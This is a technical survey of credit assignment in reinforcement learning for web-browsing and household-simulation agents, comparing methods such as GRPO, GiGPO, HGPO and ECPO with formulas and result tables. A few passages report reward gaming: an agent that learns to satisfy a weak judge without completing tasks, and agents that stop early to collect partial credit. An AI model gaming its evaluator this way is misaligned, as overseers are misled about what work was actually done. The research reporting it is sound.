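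Chen and colleagues merge two pages if their simplified addresses match and either the agent's effective actions since the address last changed are consistent or the screenshots are identical. The rule does not compare actions on earlier pages, so it can merge a results page visited before a purchase with the same page visited after it. It can also fail to merge equivalent pages, for example when a rotating advertisement makes the screenshots differ and opening a menu on one of the pages makes the actions differ.

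*BLPO* instead compares steps by the agent's progress so far, such as which objects it has found and which conditions it has met. This comparison ignores the extra scroll but takes account of the item in the cart. *BLPO* uses separate hand-written rules to recognise progress in WebShop and ALFWorld, and an unfamiliar website would need new ones.

### Estimates that age

The usefulness of a step changes as the agent learns. In the earlier example, the advantage of clicking the sort button rose from −0.05 to +0.35 once the agent had learned to avoid the sponsored product. A developer who reused the old advantage would train the improved agent not to sort.

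Methods that learn from older episodes usually apply an importance ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The importance ratio is the probability that the current policy would take action a in state s, divided by the probability under the policy that recorded the episode. If the old policy clicked the sort button 40% of the time and the new one does so 60% of the time, each recorded click is weighted by 1.5. The ratio corrects for how often the agent chooses the click but not for what the old agent did afterwards, so a click credited with −0.05 still has negative credit after the weighting.

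Correcting for the later decisions as well would mean multiplying the ratios of all later steps. Nine ratios of 1.2 multiply to 5.2, and nine of 0.8 multiply to 0.13, so a few episodes soon dominate the average. Most methods for training language models correct only individual actions or tokens, and they limit the effect of large changes. In *RMSWeb*, for example, an action with a positive advantage contributes nothing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.32. *GIPO* (2026) measured this effect on a simulated robot learning to open a door. With old data, hard limits left more samples with almost no influence than gradually reducing their weight did.

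Old episodes are still useful if the policy has not changed much. *HarnessX* (2026) stores episodes from successive versions of a model and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. If the store held 1,000 episodes and each round added 200, no episode would be more than five rounds old. *BLPO* reduces the weight of old results in its running statistics at every update. If each update multiplied the weight by 0.9, a result would keep about 35% of its original weight after ten updates.

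Some of the information in an old episode does not depend on the policy. For example, the sort button leads to a sorted list until the website changes, however well the agent shops. Keeping this information is useful because an early policy may find a good opening and then fail, while a later policy finds the ending. *TIGPO* (Gan, 2026) keeps the old steps as a map of where each action leads, so that the two fragments can join into one successful route. The old steps help calculate credit for new ones, but the model never trains on them directly.

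### Where a skill begins and ends

A browser records a sequence such as "click the search box, type, press Enter, scroll, click sort, click add to cart" without marking which actions form a skill. If a routine for finding the cheapest product includes the last click, the agent will put something in the cart even when the user only wants to compare prices. If the routine leaves out the sorting, the agent will search for products without finding the cheapest one.

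Hao and Li (2026), in *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, tested a simple rule for finding the boundaries between skills. They described each action by its type, screen position, timing and amount of text or scrolling, and cut the recording wherever two neighbouring actions differed sharply. On 2,000 synthetic office workflows with known boundaries, the rule found 80% of the boundaries, but only 42% of its cuts were correct. For example, a click in a text field followed by typing looks like a large change, although both actions belong to the same skill.

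The rule did not transfer to other sites. With the same threshold, it found only 10% of the boundaries in WebArena recordings. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cuts that were correct with the share of boundaries found, fell from 0.538 to 0.119. Choosing the threshold using WebArena's boundary labels raised the F1 score to 0.851, but a developer who had those labels would not need the rule.

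The agent can also mark the boundaries itself. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Wei (2026) instructed coding agents to announce each new hypothesis about the cause of a bug, which added 9.8% to the text they wrote. With the announcements removed, an annotator placed 24 of 40 boundaries correctly, compared with 11.5 for random placement. A mechanical rule based on test runs did no better than chance. The agent's behaviour evidently gives some indication of where the boundaries are, but they are hard to recover afterwards. Shopping tasks have nothing exactly like a hypothesis about a bug, so a web agent would need to announce something else, such as its current subgoal.

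*MolmoWeb* (2026) instead uses human demonstrations with labelled subtasks, and each subtask becomes a separate example of a skill such as searching or filtering. Even when the subtask boundaries are correct, each example starts from the browser state that the previous subtask left behind. A demonstration of filtering begins with the search results already open, so an agent that has to filter products elsewhere must first be able to reach such a page.

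The actions may also be too specific to reuse. A recorded click on element 1582 is useless on a page where that number belongs to another button. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that copying raw actions teaches a model the peculiarities of particular pages rather than the strategy that made the demonstration succeed. Its method stores skills as written procedures that also describe what progress looks like and when to stop.

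Writing such a procedure requires judging which steps helped. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) examined agents that update their own notes and skills after failed attempts at tasks such as those in WebShop and WebArena-Verified. Annotators found that the agents had recorded some harmful steps as good practice. In some cases, an agent used up its whole step budget on an exhaustive search, then saved it as a successful search strategy.

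## How far does training on the final score alone get?

Training on the final score alone works better than the problems described so far suggest. GRPO's errors about individual steps are mostly noise, which averages out over enough episodes. A developer can therefore leave the steps unscored and improve the rest of the setup: a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, tasks of suitable difficulty, a reliable check on the result, and many episodes. This approach also leaves the agent free to find its own route and avoids the errors a step scorer could introduce.

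### WebAgent-R1

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this approach in *WebAgent-R1*. They first trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate expert demonstrations (behaviour cloning). The agents then practised on 647 WebArena tasks that do not overlap with the 165 test tasks of WebArena-Lite. For each practice task, several browsers opened the same starting page, and the current policy ran one episode in each. WebArena's own program scored each episode 1 or 0, and GRPO used these scores to update the policy.

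The training is on-policy, meaning each batch of episodes comes from the current version of the model. The system doesn't store old episodes, so its estimates are unlikely to become outdated. To save memory, it replaces earlier pages in the model's input with a short placeholder but keeps the full list of actions.

Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.5% of the test tasks before any training, 20.6% after imitation and 44.8% after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B solved 6.1%, 20.0% and 33.9% at the same stages. OpenAI's o3, prompted but not trained for these sites, solved 39.4%. On the forum tasks, however, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 42.1% after imitation to 26.3% after reinforcement learning, although that is a drop of only three tasks, from 8 to 5 out of 19.

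Training went through the same three phases for both models. At first the reward climbed quickly, and the agent wrote more and took more steps. The reward then leveled off while the agent tried different strategies and learned to finish in fewer steps. In the last phase, the reward rose again, but slowly, and the number of steps settled.

Without the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-3B started reinforcement learning at a 6.1% success rate and ended slightly lower. Wei, Yao and colleagues suggest that it often wrote incomplete commands and so rarely earned a reward. The earlier formula is consistent with this explanation. At a 6.1% success rate, about 60% of groups of eight would contain no success, compared with 17% at the 20% rate the model reached after imitation.

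However, starting reinforcement learning from a higher score did not guarantee a better result. Imitating demonstrations with long written reasoning brought the same model to 24.5%, but reinforcement learning then raised it only to 30.3%. Wei, Yao and colleagues suggest that the fixed reasoning patterns left the agent less room to explore.

*WEBSERV* (2025), which describes a training environment for web agents, points out that agents in this set-up could share one web server and interfere with one another, even though each browser had its own cookies. If one agent changes a product's price while another is looking for the cheapest item, the second agent's score depends partly on the first agent's action. Averaging over more episodes removes this error only if the interference is random.

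### WebRL and its growing set of tasks

Qi, Liu and colleagues had trained agents on WebArena a year earlier in *WebRL* (2024). They described how a later error can cause a correct step to be misjudged and make it "difficult to be reused". To address this, they stored only successful episodes for reuse, which avoids judging the steps of old failures, and changed the tasks.

After each phase of training, a language model writes new tasks based on those the agent has failed. A critic estimates the agent's chance of success from the first page, and the system keeps tasks with an estimate between 0.05 and 0.75. GPT-4o then removes tasks that the sites cannot support. In one example, the agent failed to get order quantities from a best-sellers report "for the year". It could manage a rewritten task that explicitly asked for a yearly interval, and practice on that task helped it with the original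 wording.

No program exists to check these new tasks, so Qi and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the outcome. It reads the task, the list of actions and the final page, and counts the episode as a success if it gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO". It was right about 80% of the time, compared with just over 70% for GPT-4 given the same information. Agents trained with this judge improved greatly despite its errors.

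The table compares methods that all started from Llama-3.1-8B, with success rates on WebArena-Lite as the two papers report them.

| Training | How it uses the final score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | Not used | 20.6% |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | Imitates the agent's own successful episodes | 23.0% |
| DigiRL | Trains a critic, on a fixed set of tasks | 30.3% |
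| WebRL | Trains a critic, on new tasks in each phase | 42.4% |
| WebAgent-R1 | Applies GRPO without a critic, on a fixed set of tasks | 44.8% |

Qi and colleagues attribute DigiRL's weaker result to its fixed tasks, some of which were too hard for the agent to earn any reward. WebRL also improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower success rate when they stopped adding new tasks. But WebAgent-R1 scored highest, which shows that an agent can reach this level with a fixed set of tasks and no critic. Its lead over WebRL is only about four tasks out of 165, and the two methods differ in their reward, tasks and update rule, so the comparison does not show which is better.

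### Why suitable tasks make credit easier to assign

A curriculum chooses tasks to match what the agent can currently do. Its simplest benefit is that more groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. A group of eight attempts contains both 34% of the time if the agent's success rate is 5%, 99% of the time if it is 50%, and 15% of the time if it is 98%.

A curriculum can also make the final score more informative about early steps. In the ten-step task discussed earlier, a correct first step leads to success only 13% of the time. Suppose the agent practises the same kinds of step on shorter tasks until it gets 95% of them right instead of 80%. A correct first step in the long task now leads to success 63% of the time, so the final score separates good first steps from bad ones much more clearly. This advantage disappears when the agent almost never errs, because it makes too few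 wrong steps to compare with the right ones.

*OpenWebRL* creates a curriculum without writing new tasks. It discards groups in which every episode received the same reward and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed groups, so training concentrates on tasks that the agent solves some of the time. Training was less stable without this filter. The full method, which trains on live sites, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 47.0% after imitation to 67.0%. As in WebAgent-R1, the imitation stage mattered. On hard tasks, reinforcement learning added 22.3 percentage points when it followed imitation, but only 2.3 when it started from the original model.

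The same agent also came to take fewer steps, averaging 14.0 at the start of reinforcement learning and 8.9 after 80 rounds. The reward had no explicit penalty for length, and GRPO cannot single out a pointless click within an episode. But an agent that takes detours is more likely to reach the step limit and fail, so the final score can still discourage them, which probably explains the drop.

All of this depends on the judge. When *OpenWebRL* used Qwen3-VL-8B without further training to judge the episodes, the training reward rose above that of the other runs, but the agent's measured success rate ended far below theirs. The agent had learned to satisfy the judge without completing the tasks. With a judge of the same size trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts, the agent scored 67.3%, about the same as with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

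### WebGym and the value of variety

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) greatly increased the number of tasks. Its training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, and its test set has 1,167 tasks, each on a different site that does not appear in training. For each task, GPT-4o listed the facts that a successful episode must establish, and the number of facts defines the task's difficulty. GPT-4o also split large tasks into smaller ones. For example, one task asks for a forthcoming concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, with details of the pianist and the event. Its nine facts fall into three groups, from which GPT-4o could make five easier tasks.

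The training rule is even simpler than GRPO. It is an online form of rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the agent imitates its own successful episodes and ignores the rest. To reduce the credit that goes to detours, Bai and colleagues remove any step that leaves the screenshot unchanged. This filter made training noticeably more efficient, but it adds a small amount of step-level judgement, so the final result is not a pure test of outcome rewards.

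An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on the unseen sites. Prompted with the same memory instructions, GPT-4o solved 27.1%, and GPT-5 solved 29.8% of a sample of 300 tasks. The mix of tasks made a clear difference:

| Training tasks | Highest success rate on unseen sites |
|---|---|
| Mostly medium and hard, with half the subject areas removed | 31.0% |
| Mostly medium and hard, all subject areas | 34.5% |
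| Easy only | 36.9% |
| Random sample of all tasks (about 80% easy) | 38.2% |
| Random sample, with shorter step limits | 42.9% |

These are the highest points on the test curves, so they somewhat overstate performance. The easy tasks cover far more sites, which may explain their good result. With the harder mix, the agent repeated a smaller set of tasks, and its test performance began to fall after about 36,000 episodes. Bai and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Choosing tasks by difficulty alone can therefore hurt test performance if it reduces variety.

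The largest single gain in the table came from cutting the step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30. Bai and colleagues suggest that this improves credit assignment because successful episodes contain fewer low-value steps that share the credit. They did not measure credit separately, and shorter limits also push the agent to finish sooner. Limits can also be too short. In *OpenWebRL*, training with a limit of 10 steps throughout gave 60.7% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 65.0% for 15 steps. Starting with 15 and then moving to 30 gave 67.0%, the best result.

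### Giving partial credit for the result

If a task asks for five facts about a conference and the agent gets four right, an exact-match score gives it 0, the same as an agent that found nothing. A partial-credit score could give it 0.8. GRPO can then learn from a group in which no attempt fully succeeded, because an answer with four correct facts scores higher than one with two.

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) studied tasks of this kind, in which an agent gathers several facts from different pages and combines them into one answer. Exact matching rarely gave any reward on these tasks, scoring only 95 of 1,456 answers (6.5%) above zero in logged training samples. A model that could give partial credit scored 28 of 80 answers (35.0%) above zero, but the samples were different, so this is not a controlled comparison.

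The study then trained WebExplorer-8B, a web-search agent, using GRPO with partial credit. In the best run, the share of tasks for which the agent gave a final answer rose from 50.7% to 96.0%, but the share of completely correct answers rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%. The study has no matching run with an exact-match reward, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

Partial credit also rewarded the agent for stopping early. One trained agent, asked to list all the animated Angry Birds series from 2022 to 2024, stopped after five rounds with two of the seven items. It received 1.58 of a possible 1.8 points: 0.78 for correctness under a lenient matching rule, 0.3 for format and 0.5 for using its tools productively. Another answer earned 0.8 points with nothing correct. Among answers that were not fully correct, the share in which the agent stopped early with too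 few facts rose from 14% before training to 39% after the best run.

A graded score still applies to the whole episode. If the agent gets four of five facts right and beats the group average, GRPO rewards the search that produced the wrong fact along with the four that worked. Two agents that miss different facts may also both score 0.8, and their scores don't show that each found a fact the other missed.

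The final score also doesn't show whether an agent went wrong in its research or in writing its answer. In one episode, an agent looked up the submission deadlines for eight tracks of a software engineering conference. It found several different dates, then wrote "October 21, 2001" for all eight. The answer received about half marks, which doesn't show that the searches had worked and the mistake came at the end.

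### How these agents compare with the best available

The small agents described here score well below the strongest systems on Online-Mind2Web. OpenWebRL's 4-billion-parameter agent scores 67.0%. Steel's leaderboard for the benchmark, last updated on 16 April 2026, lists the commercial system Browser Use Cloud first at 97.0%. It also lists GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.53%.

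The exact order at the top is less certain. Browser Use's own comparison gives the Claude Opus 4.6 system 86% and TinyFish 81%, while Steel gives TinyFish 90.0%. Differences in judging can evidently move a score by several points. OSU NLP, which created the benchmark, keeps separate rankings for automatic and human evaluation, while Princeton's independent *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has stopped adding new models. The entries are also complete systems, including their tools and browser software. Browser Use credits part of its result to fixing hundreds of edge cases and to using browsers that are harder for websites to detect. Such work can matter a great deal, since 51 of 100 failures by OpenWebRL's agent came from blocked access or other problems with the environment, which better credit assignment would not fix.

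In a 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the highest WebVoyager score is 90.6%, from an agent built on GPT-5, which is no longer the newest model. Their own agents, trained with step-level rewards on recorded pages, scored 86.39% with 8 billion parameters and 87.64% with 32 billion. OpenWebRL's smaller agent scored 74.1%. Gaps of a few points mean little because the studies use different judges and subsets of the tasks. Scores on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are not interchangeable either. In 2025, Xue and colleagues found that leading agents scored far lower on Online-Mind2Web than their developers had reported on WebVoyager, though the best systems have since closed that gap.

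Leading developers publish little about how they train their browser agents. UI-TARS-2, ByteDance's agent for operating graphical interfaces, is a partial exception. According to *OpenWebRL*, its developers disclosed that they used PPO over many turns with several kinds of judge, but did not release the model, data or code. PPO's critic can give steps in the same episode different advantages even when the only reward comes at the end. Browser Use notes that OpenAI did not publish the judge, the test software or the results for individual tasks behind GPT-5.4's score of 93%. *OpenWebRL* describes the training data and methods behind the strongest proprietary agents as closed, so these agents' high scores are not evidence for or against step-level credit.

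## What can be learned when several episodes reach the same page?

Attempts at the same task often reach the same page. If a policy shops for the same shoes eight times, every attempt starts on the same page, and several may later reach the same list of results. Suppose the agent opens the right product in one attempt and clicks "next page" in another. What happens afterwards is evidence about which click was better. GRPO does not use this evidence because it compares only whole episodes. Feng and colleagues designed GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) to use it without training a critic or collecting more episodes.

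### How GiGPO scores a click

GiGPO starts with a rollout group (eight episodes in the experiments) and gives each episode i its usual GRPO advantage, here called the episode-level advantage A<sup>E</sup><sub>i</sub>.

Next, a program finds the anchor states, the pages that recur within the group. It uses the text of each page as the key of a lookup table and files every step under the page where the agent took it. Two pages count as the same only if their text matches exactly. Visits to an anchor state may come from different episodes, or from one episode that returns to the page.

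Each step then gets its return, discounted as before:

$$R_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{T_i} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_{i,k}$$

Here r<sub>i,k</sub> is the reward at step k of episode i, and T<sub>i</sub> is the episode's last step.

GiGPO compares these returns among all the steps filed under the same page s, a set written G(s):

$$A^{S}_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(R \text{ in } G(s))}{F}$$

F is either the standard deviation of the returns in G(s) or simply 1. The last operation adds the two advantages, with a weight ω that Feng and colleagues set to 1:

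$$A_{i,t} = A^{E}_{i} + \omega A^{S}_{i,t}$$

If a page occurs only once, its return equals the mean for that page, so A<sup>S</sup> is 0 and the step keeps its ordinary GRPO advantage. The grouping and arithmetic took about half a second of each six-minute training iteration.

### Three clicks on one results page

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with two WebShop episodes. In the first, the agent searches, opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In the second, it reaches the same results page, clicks "next page" and never finds the right item. The paper gives no numbers for this example, but a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for success are enough to calculate them.

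The purchase has a return of 1. The click on the right item comes one step earlier and has a return of 0.9. The click on the wrong item comes three steps before the purchase, so its return is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 0.729. The "next page" click has a return of 0. The returns of the three clicks have a mean of 0.543 and a standard deviation of 0.390. If these two episodes were the whole group, the episode-level advantages would be +1 and −1.

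| Click on the results page | Return | Return minus mean | Step-level advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.9 | +0.357 | +0.91 | +1.91 |
| Wrong item | 0.729 | +0.186 | +0.48 | +1.48 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.543 | −1.39 | −2.39 |

GRPO would give +1 to both clicks from the successful episode. GiGPO ranks the right item first, but the wrong item still scores above the mean because the comparison includes a failure, so its total advantage is even higher than under GRPO. The wrong item would fall below the mean only if the group had at least five clicks on the right item alongside this one wrong click and one failure.

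The gap between the right and wrong items comes entirely from the discount. Without it, both clicks would have a return of 1. The discount also lets GiGPO learn from groups in which every attempt succeeds, by favouring the actions that led to success sooner. GRPO learns nothing from these groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate such differences. Suppose a page has only two visits, with returns of 0.9 and 0.729. Their step-level advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a success and a failure. With F set to 1, the second click's advantage is only about −0.09 after the detour, but it would be −0.45 if the episode had failed.

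The "next page" click may be scored too low. Suppose the second page of results lists a suitable product, and the agent opens it but picks the wrong size before buying. The return at the first results page is then 0. If the agent clicks "next page" and succeeds in other attempts, their scores offset this one, but a group of eight attempts may contain no such success.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. With a reward only at the end, every action in a failed episode has a return of 0, so all actions taken on the same page in failed episodes get the same step-level advantage. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. At the same closed cabinet, it opened the door in one failed episode and walked away to a countertop in others. Opening the door was useful, but all these actions got an advantage of −0.46. To tell them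 apart, a method has to use other episodes to learn where each action leads, for example by merging the episodes into a graph.

### Results against GRPO

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same settings for every method. Each iteration used 128 episodes, with at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. The table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | GiGPO, F = 1 |
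|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

The improvement was largest on some of the harder chores. With F set to 1, the smaller model's success rate at finding and placing two objects rose from 53.5% to 79.5%. GiGPO also raised the success rate of a model that sees the puzzle game Sokoban as images, from 67.1% to 81.0%.

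Another group has reproduced the improvement on the smaller model. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both methods. GiGPO scored 85.5% on ALFWorld against 75.8% for GRPO, and 67.6% on WebShop against 56.8%.

An improvement of this size is also possible without step-level credit. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces groups whose outcomes are all the same and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely actions. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the 1.5B model scored 66.1% on WebShop with DAPO, about the same as with GiGPO. Adding both DAPO techniques to GiGPO raised the score to 75.0%, so the two approaches appear to fix partly different problems.

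It is less clear whether GiGPO needs the episode-level advantage. Feng and colleagues found that success fell substantially without it. In Zheng and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, however, the success rate was 89.7% with the step-level advantage alone and 90.2% with the full method. A small difference would make sense, because the returns used to compute the step-level advantage already include the final outcome.

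### When the page is the same but the history differs

GiGPO assumes that actions on the same page are comparable. Suppose a shop's page does not change when the agent adds a cola to the cart. Every successful episode then visits the sorted product list twice. The agent adds the cola on the first visit and stops on the second, with the cola already in the cart. With a discount of 0.9, adding the cola has a return of 0.9 and stopping has a return of 1.

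If all eight attempts succeed this way, the mean return on the page is 0.95, and the return for adding the cola is always below it. After division by the standard deviation, adding has an advantage of −1 and stopping has an advantage of +1. The episode-level advantage is 0 because every attempt succeeded, so it does not offset the −1, and training would discourage a click that the task requires. Failed attempts would eventually correct this, but only after the agent had started to skip the click.

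In experiments by He and colleagues, the agents see the current page and a short memory of the last two or four steps. Two visits to the same page can therefore give the policy different inputs, but GiGPO still puts them in the same group. Their method, HGPO (Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization), addresses this problem.

To measure the effect, He and colleagues grouped steps that shared both the current page and the whole remembered history. They treated the advantages within these groups as correct and compared them with the advantages from GRPO and GiGPO. Both methods deviated noticeably, GRPO more than GiGPO. Some of that deviation may be noise in the reference values, because groups with identical histories are small. He and colleagues also tried training on these groups alone, which failed.

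HGPO instead combines groups with different amounts of matching history. Group 0 contains all visits to the current page, group 1 contains those that also share the previous page, and so on up to the memory length K. HGPO calculates an advantage A<sub>k</sub> in each group and takes a weighted average:

$$A^{H} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k A_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{(k+1)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)^{\alpha}}$$

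With α set to 1 and a memory of two steps, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so groups with more shared history get more weight.

Suppose seven of the eight cola attempts succeed, and in the eighth the agent leaves the sorted list with an empty cart and fails. Adding the cola scores only +0.06 when the group contains every visit to the page, but +0.38 when it contains only visits that also share the earlier pages, because HGPO no longer compares adding the cola with stopping. The weighted average is +0.32. If all eight attempts succeed, the visits with matching histories all have the same return, so the step's advantage within those groups is zero. HGPO leaves out such groups, so the misleading page-only score remains.

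Requiring steps to share more history leaves fewer of them to compare. With a four-step memory, 90% of WebShop steps could be matched with at least one other step on the same page. Only 40% had a match that also shared the previous two pages, and 9% had one that shared the previous four. In ALFWorld, 19% had a match that also shared four earlier observations.

The next table compares the two methods in He and colleagues' experiments. Each cell gives the success rate with GiGPO, then with HGPO.

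| Model and memory | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, two steps | 90.2% → 92.8% | 84.8% → 90.2% | 66.5% → 71.5% |
| 1.5B, four steps | 93.3% → 94.9% | 91.5% → 92.1% | 73.2% → 78.1% |
| 7B, two steps | 93.3% → 95.4% | 92.2% → 92.1% | 77.6% → 78.5% |
| 7B, four steps | 95.6% → 96.0% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 77.8% → 79.3% |

HGPO helps the smaller model more. He et al. suggest that this model takes longer and more repetitive routes, so it reaches the same page with more varied histories. But on WebShop, giving the small GiGPO agent a longer memory raised its result from 66.5% to 73.2%, a larger gain than it got from switching to HGPO with the shorter memory.

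The WebShop evidence for history matching is mixed. With a two-step memory, removing the history-matched groups from HGPO raised the small model's success from 71.5% to 73.2%. With a four-step memory, the same change lowered it from 78.1% to 74.7%. The results varied by about 1.5 to 4 points between seeds, so either difference could be chance. In Fan and Liu's runs, HGPO scored higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld (87.8% versus 85.5%) but lower on WebShop (65.6% versus 67.6%).

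Fan and Liu also found that comparisons of this kind gave no signal for 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps. They attribute this to the small groups that history matching creates, but equal returns are probably a larger cause. Fan and Liu also compare steps that share only the current page, and He and colleagues found that more than 90% of steps had at least one other step to be compared with in such groups. If every episode that reaches a page fails, for example, comparing them gives no signal, however many there are.

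### Actions that succeed by luck

Even when the histories match, a few visits provide little evidence about an action. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld state that eight attempts reached. The agent took action A in seven attempts and succeeded in six of those. It took action B once and succeeded.

Without discounting, the mean return is 0.875. GiGPO gives each success a step-level advantage of +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. Action B therefore gets +0.38, while the seven uses of A average −0.05. Training shifts probability towards B because of one attempt, although A succeeded in six of its seven uses.

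Much of what Li and colleagues call a bias is noise. If the single attempt at B had failed, B would have received −1.73, which is too much blame for one unlucky attempt. These errors would largely cancel over many groups, but each update uses only a few attempts.

The problem grew as the agent improved, because a better policy chooses its preferred action more often and tries the alternatives only occasionally. Li and colleagues found that the share of recurring states where the agent had taken at least one action more than once rose from 9% to 28% during training. Other actions in those states might have been tried only once.

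Their remedy, ECPO (Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization), first groups the visits by action, treating different spellings of the same command as one action. It then moves each action's average return towards the average for the page:

$$\hat{q}_u = m + \frac{n_u}{n_u + \kappa}\,(g_u - m)$$

Here q̂<sub>u</sub> is the adjusted estimate for action u, n<sub>u</sub> is the number of times the agent took that action on the page, g<sub>u</sub> is the average return of those attempts, and m is the average return on the page. Li and colleagues set the constant κ to 2, which has the same effect as adding two attempts with return m. B's estimate falls from 1 to 0.875 + 0.125/3, or 0.917, so its lead over the page average shrinks from 0.125 to 0.042. A's estimate barely changes, from 0.857 to 0.861.

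Shrinkage is more useful when a page offers several actions. Suppose action A succeeds in all five of its attempts, B succeeds in its only attempt, and C fails in both of its attempts. Before shrinkage, A and B are both 0.25 above the page's average success rate of 0.75. Shrinkage reduces A's advantage to 0.18 and B's to 0.08, because A has five attempts behind it and B has only one.

ECPO then divides each action's distance from the page average by the spread of the adjusted estimates. With only two actions, this undoes most of the shrinkage. In the seven-to-one example, B ends up with +1.34, compared with +1.40 without the shrinkage.

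A second component reduces the weight of unreliable pages:

$$\rho_s = \tanh\!\left(\frac{n_s}{\tau}\right)\frac{B_s}{B_s + W_s}$$

n<sub>s</sub> is the number of visits to the page, and τ is a constant that Li and colleagues set to 2. B<sub>s</sub> measures how much the average return differs between actions, and W<sub>s</sub> measures how much returns vary among attempts at the same action. In the example, almost all the variation is among the attempts at A, so the weight is only 0.02 and B's score nearly disappears.

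In the experiments, however, Li and colleagues gave every page that passed their checks a weight of at least 0.5. One check excludes states early in an episode. If the example state passed all the checks, B would get +0.67, more than GiGPO gives it. The published formulas therefore do not fix the problem in the simple two-action case.

ECPO may also help because it gives every attempt at the same action the same step-level score. In the example, the seven uses of A would all get −0.22, instead of +0.38 six times and −2.65 once. That removes much of the noise and the conflict between identical clicks. Li and colleagues found that averaging by action and shrinking the estimates reduced the standard deviation of the step-level advantages by 28% to 40% at different points in training. With groups of eight, the gap between the highest and lowest advantages fell only from 21.35 to 21.03.

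Whatever the mechanism, ECPO outperformed GiGPO overall in the reported tests. The 1.5B model improved from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. The 7B model gained less, rising from 90.8% to 91.9% and from 72.4% to 74.7%. On ALFWorld, the small model reached 89.8% with action-level shrinkage alone and 89.6% with page weighting alone. ECPO did worse than GiGPO on the two-object chores, where success fell from 91.7% to 81.7%.

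More attempts per task also reduce the influence of lucky results. With GiGPO, increasing the group size from four to eight raised ALFWorld success from 71.9% to 87.5%, a much larger gain than ECPO provided at either size. ECPO still added 3.9 points with groups of ten, and it adds almost no computation, while larger groups require more episodes.

### Exact matching in simulators and on live pages

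Exact matching suits text simulators because they produce the same text for the same situation. ALFWorld builds its descriptions from templates, so two agents that reach the same closed cabinet get the same description. WebShop has a fixed catalogue and simple pages without advertisements.

Recurring pages are therefore common. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group occurred at least twice. Early in training, about 22% occurred at least ten times, partly because the agent repeated itself and gave invalid commands. By iteration 140, most states occurred six to eight times, as one would expect if eight attempts followed much the same route.

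Zheng and colleagues counted actions instead of states. During their ALFWorld training, 3.2% of actions came from an observation that occurred once in its group, and 59.0% from observations that occurred at least 16 times. Counting actions gives more weight to frequently visited states, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

A high match rate does not mean that every match is good. With eight attempts, an observation that occurs 16 times appears twice per attempt on average. Some of these repeats are loops, but others arise because the text leaves out relevant information. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after an ineffective command. If a method matches only the latest observation, it puts an agent stuck at the fridge in the same group as one stuck at the sink.

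On live websites, exact matching can also have the opposite problem of treating equivalent pages as different, because an advertisement, a stock count or a timestamp can change a page's text without changing what the agent should do. The more often this happens, the more GiGPO would behave like GRPO. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that noise and small differences can hide identical states. Zheng and colleagues warn that exact matching is brittle when irrelevant parts of an observation change or the same content is worded differently.

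*SPADER* (Shi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts by step number instead of matching pages, because search results vary too much. Its agents look for many correct answers to one question, and the method compares the third search in one attempt with the third search in the others. This works because the agent receives a reward each time it finds a new correct answer. With only a final score and no discount, every step of an episode would have the same return, so the comparison would add little to GRPO.

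Another option is to group pages that are nearly the same. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld by grouping observations with a text similarity of at least 0.9. GiGPO's success rate fell from 90.2% to 88.0% in familiar settings and stayed at about 84.8% in new ones. The looser rule therefore didn't help, but ALFWorld has few of the irrelevant changes that the rule would need to ignore on a website.

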